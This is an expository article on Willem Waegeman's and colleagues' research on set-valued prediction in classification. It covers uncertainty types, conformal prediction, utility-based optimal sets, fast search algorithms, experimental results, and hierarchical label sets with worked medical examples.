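# Willem Waegeman's research on set-valued prediction and reliable classification

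## Classifiers that answer with a set of labels

Set-valued prediction is a form of machine classification in which a program may give several candidate labels instead of exactly one. In medical diagnosis, the usual example, a program that has to name one disease will do so even when the symptoms fit three about equally well, and that guess is of little use to a doctor. A short list is often more helpful because, as Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient set-valued prediction in multi-class classification*, only the diseases on the list then need further investigation. The list has to be short because a list of every known disease would always include the right one but wouldn't help the doctor narrow down the diagnosis.

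Willem Waegeman is a professor at Ghent University in Belgium, where his group, the BioML Lab, works on machine learning and its uses in the life sciences. According to the lab's *Research* page, its work on uncertainty began with Bayes-optimal inference, which means finding the answer with the best expected score under given probabilities. His main co-authors on set-valued prediction are Thomas Mortier, a former doctoral student, Krzysztof Dembczyński of Poznań University of Technology and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich. ML Anthology's *Waegeman, Willem* page lists joint papers by Waegeman, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier from 2010 onwards. Several of them deal with the F-measure, a score that balances the share of a program's answers that are right against the share of the right answers it finds. Maximising it means searching a huge number of label combinations for the one with the best expected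 score, and the later work on set-valued prediction involves a similar search.

That later work began with a short abstract, *Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019), which outlined a general theory of which set to return. The 2021 journal paper added the proofs, algorithms and experiments. *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity* (Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) covered labels that experts have arranged in a tree, and limited how many nodes of the tree an answer may combine. Mortier defended his thesis on efficient algorithms for set-valued prediction on 23 June 2023, with Waegeman and Dembczyński as supervisors (BioML Lab, *PhD degree for Thomas Mortier*, 2023).

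Two papers add statistical guarantees. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for label sets drawn from a tree. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) covers classifiers whose probabilities are themselves uncertain.

### From probabilities to sets

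Most classifiers compute more than a label. For each input they estimate how likely each of the K possible labels is, and these class probabilities sum to one. Logistic regression and neural networks with a softmax output layer both work this way. Take a patient with five possible diagnoses, A to E:

| Label | Class probability | Running total | One minus the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
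| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| E | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Among five possible labels, A has an estimated probability of 0.5 and B has 0.3. An ordinary classifier returns A, with an estimated 50% chance of being wrong. A set-valued classifier can return any of the 31 non-empty sets of these labels. The probability that a set contains the true label is the sum of its members' probabilities, so {A, B} has a probability of 0.8.

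One of the 31 sets contains all five labels, and returning it amounts to abstaining because it rules nothing out. Older classifiers with a "reject option" can either name one label or decline to answer, so they can use only six of the 31 sets. In 2019, Mortier and colleagues treated set-valued prediction as a generalisation of the reject option, since it also allows partial answers of two, three or four labels.

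The simplest way to pick a set is the top-k rule, which returns the k most probable labels. With k = 2 the patient gets {A, B}, and with k = 3 {A, B, C}. But k is the same for every patient. Under k = 3, a patient whose probability for A is 0.99 still gets three labels, although a smaller set would be sensible. A patient for whom all five labels are equally likely also gets three, when a larger set would be sensible. Mortier and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2021 with a dim photograph of a cow. The classifier's first choice was "sheep", and its five most probable labels included the cow but also a car and a motorbike.

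A threshold on the running total adapts better. The rule adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.8 the patient gets {A, B}, while a patient with 0.99 for A gets {A} alone. But the set can change abruptly: raise the level from 0.80 to 0.81 and C comes in. The rule also takes no account of how little the next label contributes. Suppose that the 0.2 left over after A and B belonged to twenty rare diseases with 0.01 each. A level of 0.9 would then add ten of them, and the doctor would have twelve candidates to check instead of two. (A third simple rule keeps every label whose own probability exceeds some cut-off. It avoids the ten rare diseases, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off.)

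### Two kinds of uncertainty

All these rules take the class probabilities as given, but the same five probabilities could be based on very different evidence. The classifier may have learned from ten thousand patients with exactly these symptoms, half of whom had disease A, or from four patients who were only roughly similar.

Statisticians call the uncertainty in the well-documented case aleatoric. It comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the probabilities, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) illustrates the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however much they know about it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure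 whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but they can look it up in a dictionary.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. Two diseases may be impossible to tell apart from a patient's temperature, and no number of further temperature readings will help. With a blood test as well, they may be easy to distinguish. That would reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, but it would probably increase the epistemic uncertainty, because the model would have more to learn.

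The distinction matters most when a decision can wait. In *Reliable classification*, Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014) give the example of a doctor who realises that her doubt comes from not knowing enough about a disease, and who can then consult the literature or ask a colleague. The paper is one origin of the phrase "reliable classification" in this circle of researchers. Dembczyński and Hüllermeier co-wrote it, but Waegeman did not. A reliable classifier is meant to indicate when it lacks the grounds for a definite answer, and Senge and colleagues wanted its output to show the reason as well.

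Their method, which handles two classes, treats a class as plausible to the extent that some model fits the data well and gives that class a high probability. The degree to which both classes are plausible is the epistemic uncertainty, and the degree to which neither is plausible is the aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a coin is known to be fair, no credible model gives heads or tails a high probability, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If nothing is known about the coin, one credible model has it always landing heads and another always tails, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Standard Bayesian prediction averages over the models and gives one half in both situations, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

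Corani and Zaffalon (2008) used the word "reliable" before Senge and colleagues did. In *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, it described a classifier that returns several labels when the data are too limited to settle on one. Ten years later, *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Destercke, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2018) defined reliability as the possibility of partial abstention when the classifier is uncertain. Senge and colleagues added the requirement that a reliable classifier distinguish between the two sources of uncertainty.

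Waegeman's first papers on set-valued prediction do not meet that demand. The 2021 paper states that it models only aleatoric uncertainty, since it builds each set from a single list of class probabilities. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using *probly*, a software package and benchmark from Hüllermeier's group. An ordinary single classifier was highly competitive with methods that also represent epistemic uncertainty when the task was to abstain on the cases most likely to go wrong, but several of those methods clearly beat it at spotting images unlike anything in the training data.

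### Split conformal prediction

A user who distrusts the class probabilities can check them against cases with known answers. Conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns such a check into a guarantee about how often the set contains the true label. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for an error rate ε of 0.1:

1. Train the classifier, but keep back some labelled cases that play no part in the training. Say there are N = 99 of them.
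2. Score each held-out case by one minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label. If the classifier thought the truth very likely, the score is near zero. If the truth came as a surprise, the score is near one.
3. Compute (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounding up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. For a new patient, work out the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and keep every label that scores 0.85 or less. This is the same as keeping every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

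For the patient in the table, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.70, so both stay in the set. C, at 0.90, is excluded, as are D and E, which leaves {A, B}. In effect, the method is the rule with a cut-off on each label's own probability, except that the cut-off now comes from the held-out cases.

The guarantee assumes only that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If there are no ties, the unknown score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 known scores. It therefore falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. The formula uses N + 1 rather than N because the new patient counts too. If the hospital starts to see a different kind of patient, the argument no longer holds.

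This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier gives low probabilities to the true labels, so the 90th score moves up towards one and the sets grow until they contain the true label often enough. In Mortier and colleagues' 2021 experiments, this same score produced very large sets on two text collections with about 12,000 labels each.

The method guarantees only marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε on average over all inputs. The classifier can therefore estimate that {A, B} contains this patient's disease with probability 0.8, even though the method guarantees 0.9. Conditional coverage would require a probability of at least 1 − ε for each input separately. If C(X) is the set that the method returns for an input X with true label Y, marginal coverage means P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε, and conditional coverage means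 P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x.

The two can differ widely. If one patient in ten is a hard case, a method whose sets contain the right disease for every easy patient and no hard one has a marginal coverage of 90%. It meets its target but fails the patients who most need a careful answer. Real methods are rarely so uneven, but Javanmardi and colleagues note that the score in step 2 can favour easy examples, where one label has most of the probability. In an extreme case, a patient with seven equally likely diagnoses would get no label at all, because each diagnosis would have a probability of about 0.14, below the cut-off of 0.15. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient who has just had a test wants to know how far to trust her own result, and she cannot learn that from the test's average performance.

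### Choosing the most useful set

Even with perfect conditional coverage, a set may not be useful. Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the size of the set vary. The rival approach gives each possible set a score, called a utility, which is zero if the set misses the true label and otherwise falls as the set gets larger. The classifier then returns the set with the highest expected utility under its class probabilities. Unlike a fixed error rate, this allows a slightly higher risk of missing the true label when a much shorter list may be worth it. However, the choice is only as good as the probabilities, and the method uses no held-out cases to correct them.

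Waegeman and his co-authors credit several earlier groups with this approach. Corani and Zaffalon built a set-valued counterpart of naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, and showed in 2008 that it gave several labels on the kind of cases where ordinary naive Bayes became much less accurate. In 2009 del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde, who called the task nondeterministic classification, scored sets with measures from information retrieval, such as the F-measure, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding the set that scores best on that measure. In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012), Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá derived a way of scoring sets from explicit assumptions. Part of their score depends on how strongly the user dislikes risk, because a cautious user prefers a set of two labels that surely contains the truth to a random guess between them.

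This earlier work had not provided a fast way to find the best set under a broad range of utilities when there are many labels. A computer can check the 31 possible sets of five labels one by one, but a thousand labels allow 2<sup>1000</sup> − 1 sets, a 302-digit number that is far too large for this approach.

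## Scoring a set by its utility and finding the best one

The scoring rule is the first step in getting around that 302-digit number. In their 2021 theory, Mortier and colleagues make the score of a correct set depend only on its size. A set of s labels scores g(s) if it contains the true label and zero if it doesn't, and g(s) falls as s grows.

Since the classifier doesn't know the true label, it averages the score over its class probabilities. Labels outside the set contribute nothing to this average, and each label inside contributes g(s) times its own probability. The result is

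expected utility = g(s) × P(set),

where P(set) is the sum of the members' probabilities. For the patient with five possible diagnoses, {A, B} has an expected utility of 0.8 × g(2). The Bayes-optimal set is the one for which this product is largest.

### Choosing g

The table shows five common choices of g and the expected utilities they produce for this patient. The highest value in each row is in bold.

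| Utility | g(s) | {A} | {A, B} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D} | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 1/s | **0.500** | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| δ = 1.6, γ = 0.6 | 1.6/s − 0.6/s² | 0.500 | **0.520** | 0.420 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| F1 | 2/(1 + s) | 0.500 | **0.533** | 0.450 | 0.384 | 0.333 |
| δ = 2.2, γ = 1.2 | 2.2/s − 1.2/s² | 0.500 | **0.640** | 0.540 | 0.456 | 0.392 |
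| F5 | 26/(25 + s) | 0.500 | 0.770 | 0.836 | 0.861 | **0.867** |

F1 and F5 belong to the F-measure family, g(s) = (1 + β²)/(β² + s), in which a larger β means a smaller penalty for extra labels. With β = 1, the best set for the patient is {A, B}. With β = 5, the penalty is so mild that the best set contains all five labels, which gives the doctor no information.

Precision has the opposite fault, because it never scores a larger set above the single most probable label. It gives a correct set of s labels a score of 1/s, which is the chance that a random guess from the set is right. The expected score is then P(set)/s, the average probability of the set's members, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. Mortier and colleagues give the example of a task with 100 labels, ten of which have a probability of 0.1 each. The sensible answer is the set of those ten, which is certain to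 contain the truth. It scores 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, but so does any one of the ten on its own, even though that answer would be wrong nine times out of ten. Under F1, the set of ten scores 2/11, or about 0.18, while a single label still scores 0.1.

The same reasoning shows that if g(s) is below 1/s for some size s, no set of that size can be the best answer. If g(s) is below 1/s for every size above one, the classifier always returns a single label. A useful g therefore has to exceed 1/s for all sizes above one.

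The δ, γ family, which Zaffalon and colleagues introduced, needs only one parameter. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, write it as g(s) = θ/s − (θ − 1)/s², so the two versions in the table have θ = 1.6 and θ = 2.2. At θ = 1 it equals precision. A correct pair scores (θ + 1)/4, which reaches 1 at θ = 3. Above 3, a correct pair would score higher than a correct single label even when the classifier was certain, so sensible values lie between 1 and 3.

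The right θ for a particular user within that range is partly a matter of taste. Lopes de Souza and colleagues knew of no practical method for finding it, so they proposed one that shows the user how two classifiers did on the same few cases and asks which classifier is better. Suppose one classifier always predicts a single label and is right 80% of the time, while a more cautious one is right with a single label 65% of the time and with a pair of labels another 20%. At θ = 2 a correct pair scores 0.75, so both classifiers average 0.80. A user who prefers the cautious one has a θ above 2, and a user who prefers the other has a θ below 2. Each comparison halves the remaining range. In simulations on six data sets, each comparison needed between 4 and 12 example cases. That seems manageable, but real users have yet to try the method.

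### Abstention as a special case

With a reject option, the classifier can predict only a single label or the full set, which counts as abstaining. A correct label scores 1 and abstaining scores 1 − α, where α is the penalty. The full set always contains the true label, so its expected utility is 1 − α, while the expected utility of the best single label is that label's probability. The classifier should therefore abstain when its top probability is below 1 − α. *Reliable Multilabel Classification* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2020) traces research on such rules back to Chow and Hellman in 1970.

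With α = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7, so the patient in the table, whose top probability is 0.5, gets no diagnosis at all. (The penalty has to stay below 1 − 1/K. The top probability is never less than 1/K, so under a larger penalty the classifier would never abstain.)

To allow sets of every size, Mortier and colleagues generalised the reject option to

g(s) = 1 − α((s − 1)/(K − 1))<sup>β</sup>.

The fraction runs from 0 for a single label to 1 for the full set, so a single label still scores 1 and the full set 1 − α. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β of the F-measure, controls how the score falls between them. At β = 1, each extra label lowers the score by the same amount. When β is above 1, the first extra labels lower it least, which suits applications where a large set does little harm. They lower it most when β is below 1. As β approaches zero, the score of every set of two or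 more labels approaches 1 − α. The full set is then the best of these sets because it has the highest probability, so the rule becomes plain abstention again.

With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the five candidate sets in the table have expected utilities of 0.50, 0.74, 0.765, 0.744 and 0.70. The prediction for the patient is therefore {A, B, C}, even though the penalty for full abstention is the same as before.

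In this family, g can drop below 1/s if α is too large or β is too small. With 100 labels and the largest allowed α, 0.99, β has to be at least about 0.15.

### Why K sets are enough

The table shows only five of the patient's 31 possible sets, but none of the others could score higher. Sets of the same size s have the same g(s), so the best of them is the one with the highest total probability, which contains the s most probable labels. Apart from ties, this leaves one candidate for each size, or K in all. With a thousand labels, the classifier has to compare a thousand products.

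This is the first theorem of the 2021 paper, and it holds for every g. The argument also applies to tasks in which several labels can be true at once, such as the topics of a news article, and the classifier may decide on some labels and abstain on others. Nguyen and Hüllermeier show that if the loss is a sum over labels and the penalty depends only on the number of abstentions, it is enough to sort the labels by expected loss and then choose how many to decide.

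### When the search can stop early

In every row of the table, once the expected utility has fallen it never recovers. A search that adds labels one at a time and stops at the first fall would find the right answer each time. The second theorem states when this is safe: the sequence 1/g(1), 1/g(2), 1/g(3) and so on has to be convex, meaning that

1/g(s + 1) ≤ (1/g(s) + 1/g(s + 2))/2 for every s up to K − 2.

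In other words, each step up in the sequence is at least as large as the one before.

The proof is easiest to follow if expected utility is written as a fraction, the set's total probability divided by 1/g(s), where s is the number of labels in the set. Under F1 the denominator is (1 + s)/2, so it is 1 for one label and grows by 0.5 with each further label. Label A has probability 0.5, so the expected utility of {A} is 0.5/1 = 0.5. Adding B adds 0.3 to the numerator and 0.5 to the denominator. The ratio of these additions is 0.6, which is above 0.5, so expected utility rises to 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533. Adding C adds 0.1 to the numerator and 0.5 to the denominator, a ratio of only 0.2, so expected utility falls to 0.9/2 = 0.45.

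Suppose that adding a label lowers the overall rate. The new overall rate is a weighted average of the old one and the label's own rate, so the label's own rate must be lower than both overall rates. The next label is no more probable and, by convexity, adds at least as much to the rate's denominator. Its own rate is therefore no higher, so it lowers the overall rate again, as does every label after it.

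Under F5, each extra label raises the reciprocal of the utility by only 1/26. Label E has a probability of 0.04, and dividing that by 1/26 gives 1.04. This is more than the expected utility of the set without E, so E is still included. The reciprocal grows in equal steps for precision and all F-measures, and in increasing steps for the δ, γ utilities in the table, so all of them meet the convexity condition.

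Plain abstention does not meet this condition. Take six labels, one with a probability of 0.5 and five with 0.1 each, and let g be 0.7 for every set larger than one. The expected utility starts at 0.50, falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for two labels, and then climbs through 0.49, 0.56 and 0.63 to 0.70 for the full set. A search that stopped at the first fall would return the single label and miss the full set, which is the best answer. The second label raises the expected utility only if its probability is more than about 0.43 times that of the first, while any later label with a probability above zero raises it. For plain abstention the early fall hardly matters, because it is enough to compare the top label with the full set. In the generalised form with a small β, however, the search may have to go through all K sets.

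Mortier and colleagues also remark that a g below 1/s for some s cannot meet the convexity condition, but this is wrong as published. For g(s) = 1/s², the values of 1/g(s) start 1, 4, 9, 16, and the differences between them (3, 5 and 7) keep growing. This g therefore meets the condition, even though g(2) is 1/4, which is below 1/2. The remark becomes true if we also assume that g(1) = 1 and g(K) is at least 1/K, because convex values of 1/g(s) that start at 1 and end no higher than K cannot rise above s in between. Neither theorem depends on the remark. Anyone who designs a new g should check both that it meets the convexity condition and that g(s) is never below 1/s, since a g like 1/s² meets the first requirement but never leads to a prediction with more than one label.

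### Three algorithms

The exact algorithm, SVBOP-Full (short for set-valued Bayes-optimal prediction), follows from the two theorems. It computes all K class probabilities, sorts them, and adds labels from most to least probable until the expected utility falls. Sorting takes a number of steps proportional to K log K, but computing the probabilities usually takes longer. Stopping early doesn't reduce that work, because the algorithm computes all the probabilities before it starts adding labels. The two faster algorithms avoid this work by producing the most probable labels one at a time, without examining every label.

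SVBOP-HSG treats the task as a search for nearest neighbours. In many classifiers, including neural networks with a softmax output, each label has a vector of weights, and the label's probability rises with the inner product of that vector and the input's features. The most probable labels are therefore those with the largest inner products. An extra coordinate can give all the weight vectors the same length, so that the largest inner products belong to the vectors closest to the input. The algorithm looks for these vectors in a layered graph that links similar ones, with only a few vectors in the top layer and more in each layer below. It moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the input, then drops a layer and continues. If it has used all the labels it found and the expected utility has not yet fallen, it doubles the number requested and searches again.

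The search doesn't compute the softmax denominator, a sum over all K labels. That sum is the same for every candidate set, so it doesn't affect which set has the highest utility. The graph search is approximate and can miss a probable label. It also doesn't speed up training.

SVBOP-HF replaces the classifier with a tree of small classifiers. Each node divides its probability among its children, and a label's probability is the product along the path from the root. If respiratory diseases get 0.7 and influenza gets 0.6 of that, influenza has a probability of 0.42. The algorithm keeps a queue of nodes and always opens the most probable one. A child can't be more probable than its parent, so labels reach the front of the queue in order of decreasing probability. In the best case the number of nodes it visits grows with the logarithm of K, and in the worst case it visits the whole tree. Training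 is faster too, since each example affects only the classifiers on one path. The tree can come from experts or from an automatic grouping of similar labels. Here it only speeds up the search, and the answer may combine labels from any of its branches.

This search always finds the best set for the probabilities the tree gives. Any loss compared with the exact algorithm comes from the tree's probabilities, which tend to be less accurate than those of one large classifier.

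The 2021 experiments compared the algorithms on five data sets. Each cell below gives the average F1 utility, multiplied by 100, and the processor time per test case.

| Data set | Labels | Exact | Neighbour search | Expert tree | Learned tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOI.BIN (images) | 1,000 | 96.38 (4.89 ms) | 96.23 (2.55 ms) | – | 93.46 (0.28 ms) |
| Bacteria | 2,659 | 94.60 (3.84 ms) | 93.16 (1.83 ms) | 94.46 (0.26 ms) | 93.38 (0.14 ms) |
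| Proteins | 3,485 | 83.89 (13.53 ms) | 69.83 (10.95 ms) | 81.17 (0.24 ms) | 80.18 (0.11 ms) |
| DMOZ (text) | 11,939 | 40.91 (55.04 ms) | 40.13 (2.67 ms) | – | 22.79 (10.94 ms) |
| LSHTC1 (text) | 12,166 | 42.78 (46.13 ms) | 42.30 (8.28 ms) | 40.96 (0.52 ms) | 39.19 (1.15 ms) |

On LSHTC1, the neighbour search was more than five times as fast as the exact algorithm and lost about half a point of utility. The expert tree was almost 90 times as fast and lost 1.8 points. It also cut training time from nearly 20 hours to about nine minutes. Two versions of Fagin's algorithm, an older exact method designed to avoid checking every label, did not help. They gave the same answers as the exact algorithm but took 673 and 375 milliseconds per case.

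On Proteins, however, the neighbour search lost 14 points and was barely faster. The paper says the search performs very close to the exact algorithm on all data sets, but this is inconsistent with its own figures for Proteins. The share of cases in which the top label was correct also fell by 14 points, from 83.59% to 69.58%, so the search was apparently missing the most probable label itself.

The learned tree failed on DMOZ for a different reason. Its top label was correct almost as often as the exact algorithm's (38.03% against 40.41%), but its sets had 7.15 labels on average instead of 3.52. The tree's probabilities were good enough for ranking the labels but not for choosing how many to return. Returning only the top label would have scored 38.03 instead of 22.79.

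### What set size leaves out

This speed depends on the strong assumption that only the size of a correct set matters. Two sets of the same size that both contain the true disease score the same, even if one also includes a deadly disease and the other a harmless one. The utility also gives no extra credit for including an unlikely disease because it is dangerous. If D is the deadly disease in the example, its probability of 0.06 keeps it off the list under F1, just as it would if D were harmless.

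Size also doesn't reflect how similar the classes in a set are. Lopes de Souza and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car. One classifier returns a set with the car and two other vehicles, and another returns a set with the car and an animal. The second set is smaller, but it is not obvious that users would prefer it.

A simple remedy is to weight each disease by its severity, as *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (2023) suggests for the related task of finding diagnoses that are missing from hospital records. If a correct set scored g(s) times the weight of the true disease, both theorems would still hold, with the labels sorted by weight times probability. If D has a weight of 10 and the other diseases have a weight of 1, the best set under F1 changes from {A, B} to {A, D}. The set now includes the deadly disease, but the probability that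 it contains the true disease falls from 0.80 to 0.56. Whether that is a good trade is a medical question, and the answer depends entirely on the weight of 10.

Other work lets the score depend on which wrong labels accompany the right one. Yang, Destercke and Masson (2017), in *The Costs of Indeterminacy*, gave a general formula for scoring sets when some errors are worse than others. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, gave the first fast way to find the best set under such a score. Their example is a drone that looks for leaf diseases and calls an expert to the farm. If each expert covers one kind of plant, a prediction with the right plant but the wrong disease still brings the right expert, so it deserves some reward.

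In their utility, each label in the set has a reward that depends on the true label, and the utility is g(s) times the sum of these rewards. The expected utility is therefore g(s) times the sum of the labels' expected rewards. The earlier argument still holds with expected rewards in place of probabilities, and early stopping remains valid if θ is within a range that depends on the rewards. Computing the expected rewards takes about K² steps.

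This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Every correct label earns a reward of 1, so the rewards can reflect a disease's severity only indirectly, for instance through a partial reward for suspecting a deadly disease that turns out to be absent. A sum of separate rewards also can't express every preference about combinations of labels. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a doctor who wants the candidates to come from few disease categories, so a second disease from a category already on the list should be penalized less than the first. Someone also has to supply a reward for each pair of labels, which means 25 numbers for five diagnoses but about 148 million for the 12,166 labels of LSHTC1.

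## Sets of labels in a class hierarchy

A class hierarchy records which labels belong together without requiring a separate reward for every pair of labels. Experts in many fields have already built one, such as the International Classification of Diseases or the botanical taxonomy. Each node of the tree stands for a set of labels. The root contains all of them, a leaf contains one, and a node in between contains every label below it. For example, "respiratory disease" contains influenza, asthma and pneumonia.

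Many methods for hierarchical classification return a single node, which has a name that people understand but can contain a very large number of labels. Suppose a classifier has to identify where a photograph was taken, using a tree that runs from continents through countries to districts. If a French district and a Dutch one are about equally likely, the smallest node that includes both is Europe, so a single-node answer that covers them has to be at least that large. A method that can return any set of labels might name only those two districts, but for a harder photograph it might list dozens around the world. In 2022 Mortier and colleagues proposed a compromise that combines a few nodes, giving answers such as "France or the Netherlands".

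### Counting nodes

The representation complexity of a set is the smallest number of nodes that together make up exactly that set. In an example from Mortier and colleagues, a tree of eight labels splits into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, then into neighbouring pairs, then into single labels. The set {1, 2, 4, 7, 8} has a representation complexity of three, because it consists of the pair {1, 2}, the label 4 and the pair {7, 8}.

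Limiting the number of nodes can make a set larger. Suppose the answer has to contain labels 1, 2 and 5. The root is the only node that contains all three, so a one-node answer has all eight labels. With two nodes, {1, 2} and 5, the answer has only those three.

### Searching under two limits

In the 2022 version of the problem, the user limits the set to at most k labels and at most r nodes. The classifier returns the most probable set within both limits.

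These hard limits replace the utility function g(s). They are easier to choose, since a doctor may well know that she can investigate five diseases, but they adapt less well to each case. When r has no limit, the problem reduces to the top-k rule. Like that rule, the method can return extra labels even when the classifier is almost certain of one.

Mortier and colleagues compared three exact ways of finding the best set. The first lists every allowed set as a row of zeros and ones in a matrix, then multiplies the matrix by the class probabilities to get each set's probability. With 256 labels, k = 5 and r = 3, the matrix has about 3.4 million rows, and the method took 4.3 seconds per image. On the three largest data sets, it ran out of memory for any r above one.

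The second treats the task as a knapsack problem. Each node is an item whose value is its probability and whose weight is its number of labels. The knapsack holds at most r items with a total weight of k, and it can't hold both a node and one of that node's ancestors, because their labels overlap. A standard integer programming solver then finds the best selection.

The third is a tree search. Suppose the classifier gives the eight labels these probabilities, with k = 3 and r = 2:

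| Half | Pair | Single labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2, 3, 4}: 0.54 | {1, 2}: 0.49 | 1: 0.34, 2: 0.15 |
| | {3, 4}: 0.05 | 3: 0.03, 4: 0.02 |
| {5, 6, 7, 8}: 0.46 | {5, 6}: 0.30 | 5: 0.27, 6: 0.03 |
| | {7, 8}: 0.16 | 7: 0.09, 8: 0.07 |

As in the group's 2021 tree algorithm, the search always takes the most probable node from a queue:

1. The root and {1, 2, 3, 4} have too many labels, so the search replaces each with its children.
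2. {1, 2} fits, so the search looks for a second node to go with it. {5, 6, 7, 8} and {5, 6} would make the set too large, but label 5 fits and gives {1, 2, 5}, with a probability of 0.76. Everything left in the queue is less probable than label 5, so {1, 2} has no better partner.
3. Back at the choice of the first node, the search splits {1, 2} and then {5, 6, 7, 8}, which is too large. Label 1 comes next. Its best partner is {5, 6}, for a total of 0.64, which is less than 0.76.
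4. Label 1 is a leaf, so the search stops and returns {1, 2, 5}.

The search examined nine nodes, counting repeats, while the matrix method would have compared 60 sets.

The search can stop at the first leaf because no untried answer can be more probable than the best one it has already found. Any node still in the queue is no more probable than the leaf and has at least as many labels. If an answer uses such a node but not the leaf, replacing the node with the leaf keeps the answer within both limits and doesn't lower its probability. The search has already tried the answers that use the leaf.

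For a complete binary tree, Mortier and colleagues give an upper bound of (log<sub>2</sub> K)<sup>r</sup> on the running time, but it holds only in favourable cases. If all labels are about equally likely, every group is more probable than any single label, so the search opens nearly all the groups before it reaches a leaf. On real data the search was much quicker, examining about ten nodes per image with 1,000 plant species and r = 3.

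### What the extra nodes bought

The plant images come from PlantCLEF 2015, a collection in which many species look alike. One photograph shows a greater periwinkle, *Vinca major*. With k = 5 and one node, the prediction was a columbine, which has similar flowers. With two nodes, the prediction also included the periwinkle genus, which contains the correct species.

The table shows how often the set contained the true label when k was 5, for the plants and for bacterial gene sequences. The last two rows give the accuracy of the top label and the approximate processor time per case.

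| | Plants, tree search | Plants, knapsack | Bacteria, tree search | Bacteria, knapsack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One node | 0.4645 | 0.5236 | 0.8398 | 0.6369 |
| Up to two nodes | 0.5642 | 0.6226 | 0.9353 | 0.7205 |
| Up to three nodes | 0.6099 | 0.6690 | 0.9608 | 0.7606 |
| No limit on nodes | 0.6626 | 0.7187 | 0.9802 | 0.7931 |
| Top label correct | 0.4278 | 0.4949 | 0.8006 | 0.5929 |
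| Time per case | 1 ms | 70 ms | 0.5 ms | 1,060 ms |

Three nodes recovered most of what the one-node limit had cost. (The tree-search figures without a limit come from the 2021 algorithm.)

Both methods are exact, so the differences in accuracy come from the classifiers they used. The tree search used a hierarchical classifier, which estimates the probability of each branch in turn, and the knapsack method used a flat one. On the plants, the flat classifier did better with two nodes than the hierarchical one did with three. On the bacteria, the hierarchical classifier was far more accurate, perhaps because the taxonomy is more clearly reflected in gene sequences than in photographs.

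It may not be necessary to choose between speed and accuracy on the plants. Mortier and colleagues present the tree search as a method for hierarchical classifiers, but the search uses only the probability of each node, which a flat classifier can supply by adding up the probabilities of the labels below that node. They did not test this combination.

Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024) objected in *Conformal Structured Prediction* that the 2022 method has no coverage guarantee and sometimes covers the true label in half of all cases or fewer. The one-node result for plants, 46%, supports their objection. The method fixes the size of the answer but does not control coverage.

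### A threshold for cell types

A threshold on the probability instead lets the size of the set vary. Waegeman's group studied this approach in biology, where researchers measure the gene activity of single cells and then label each cell by type. Many annotation programs label a cell "unknown" when their confidence is low. With a hierarchy, they can reject the label only partially and return, say, "T cell" instead of a particular kind of T cell.

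*Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option* (Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues, 2024) compares no rejection, full rejection and partial rejection on five data sets from mice, humans and fruit flies. It uses three standard classifiers, each in a flat and a hierarchical version, and varies the rejection threshold from 0 to 1. For a flat classifier, partial rejection starts at the most probable cell type and moves up towards the root until it reaches a node whose probability is at least the threshold.

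Partial rejection left substantially fewer cells without any label. Some gain was inevitable for the flat classifiers, since the option of a broader label can only reduce the number of "unknown" cells. The accuracy scores count a correct broad label as fully correct, so they don't measure how much detail the labels lost. In most comparisons the hierarchical classifiers rejected fewer labels than the flat ones at low thresholds, with similar accuracy.

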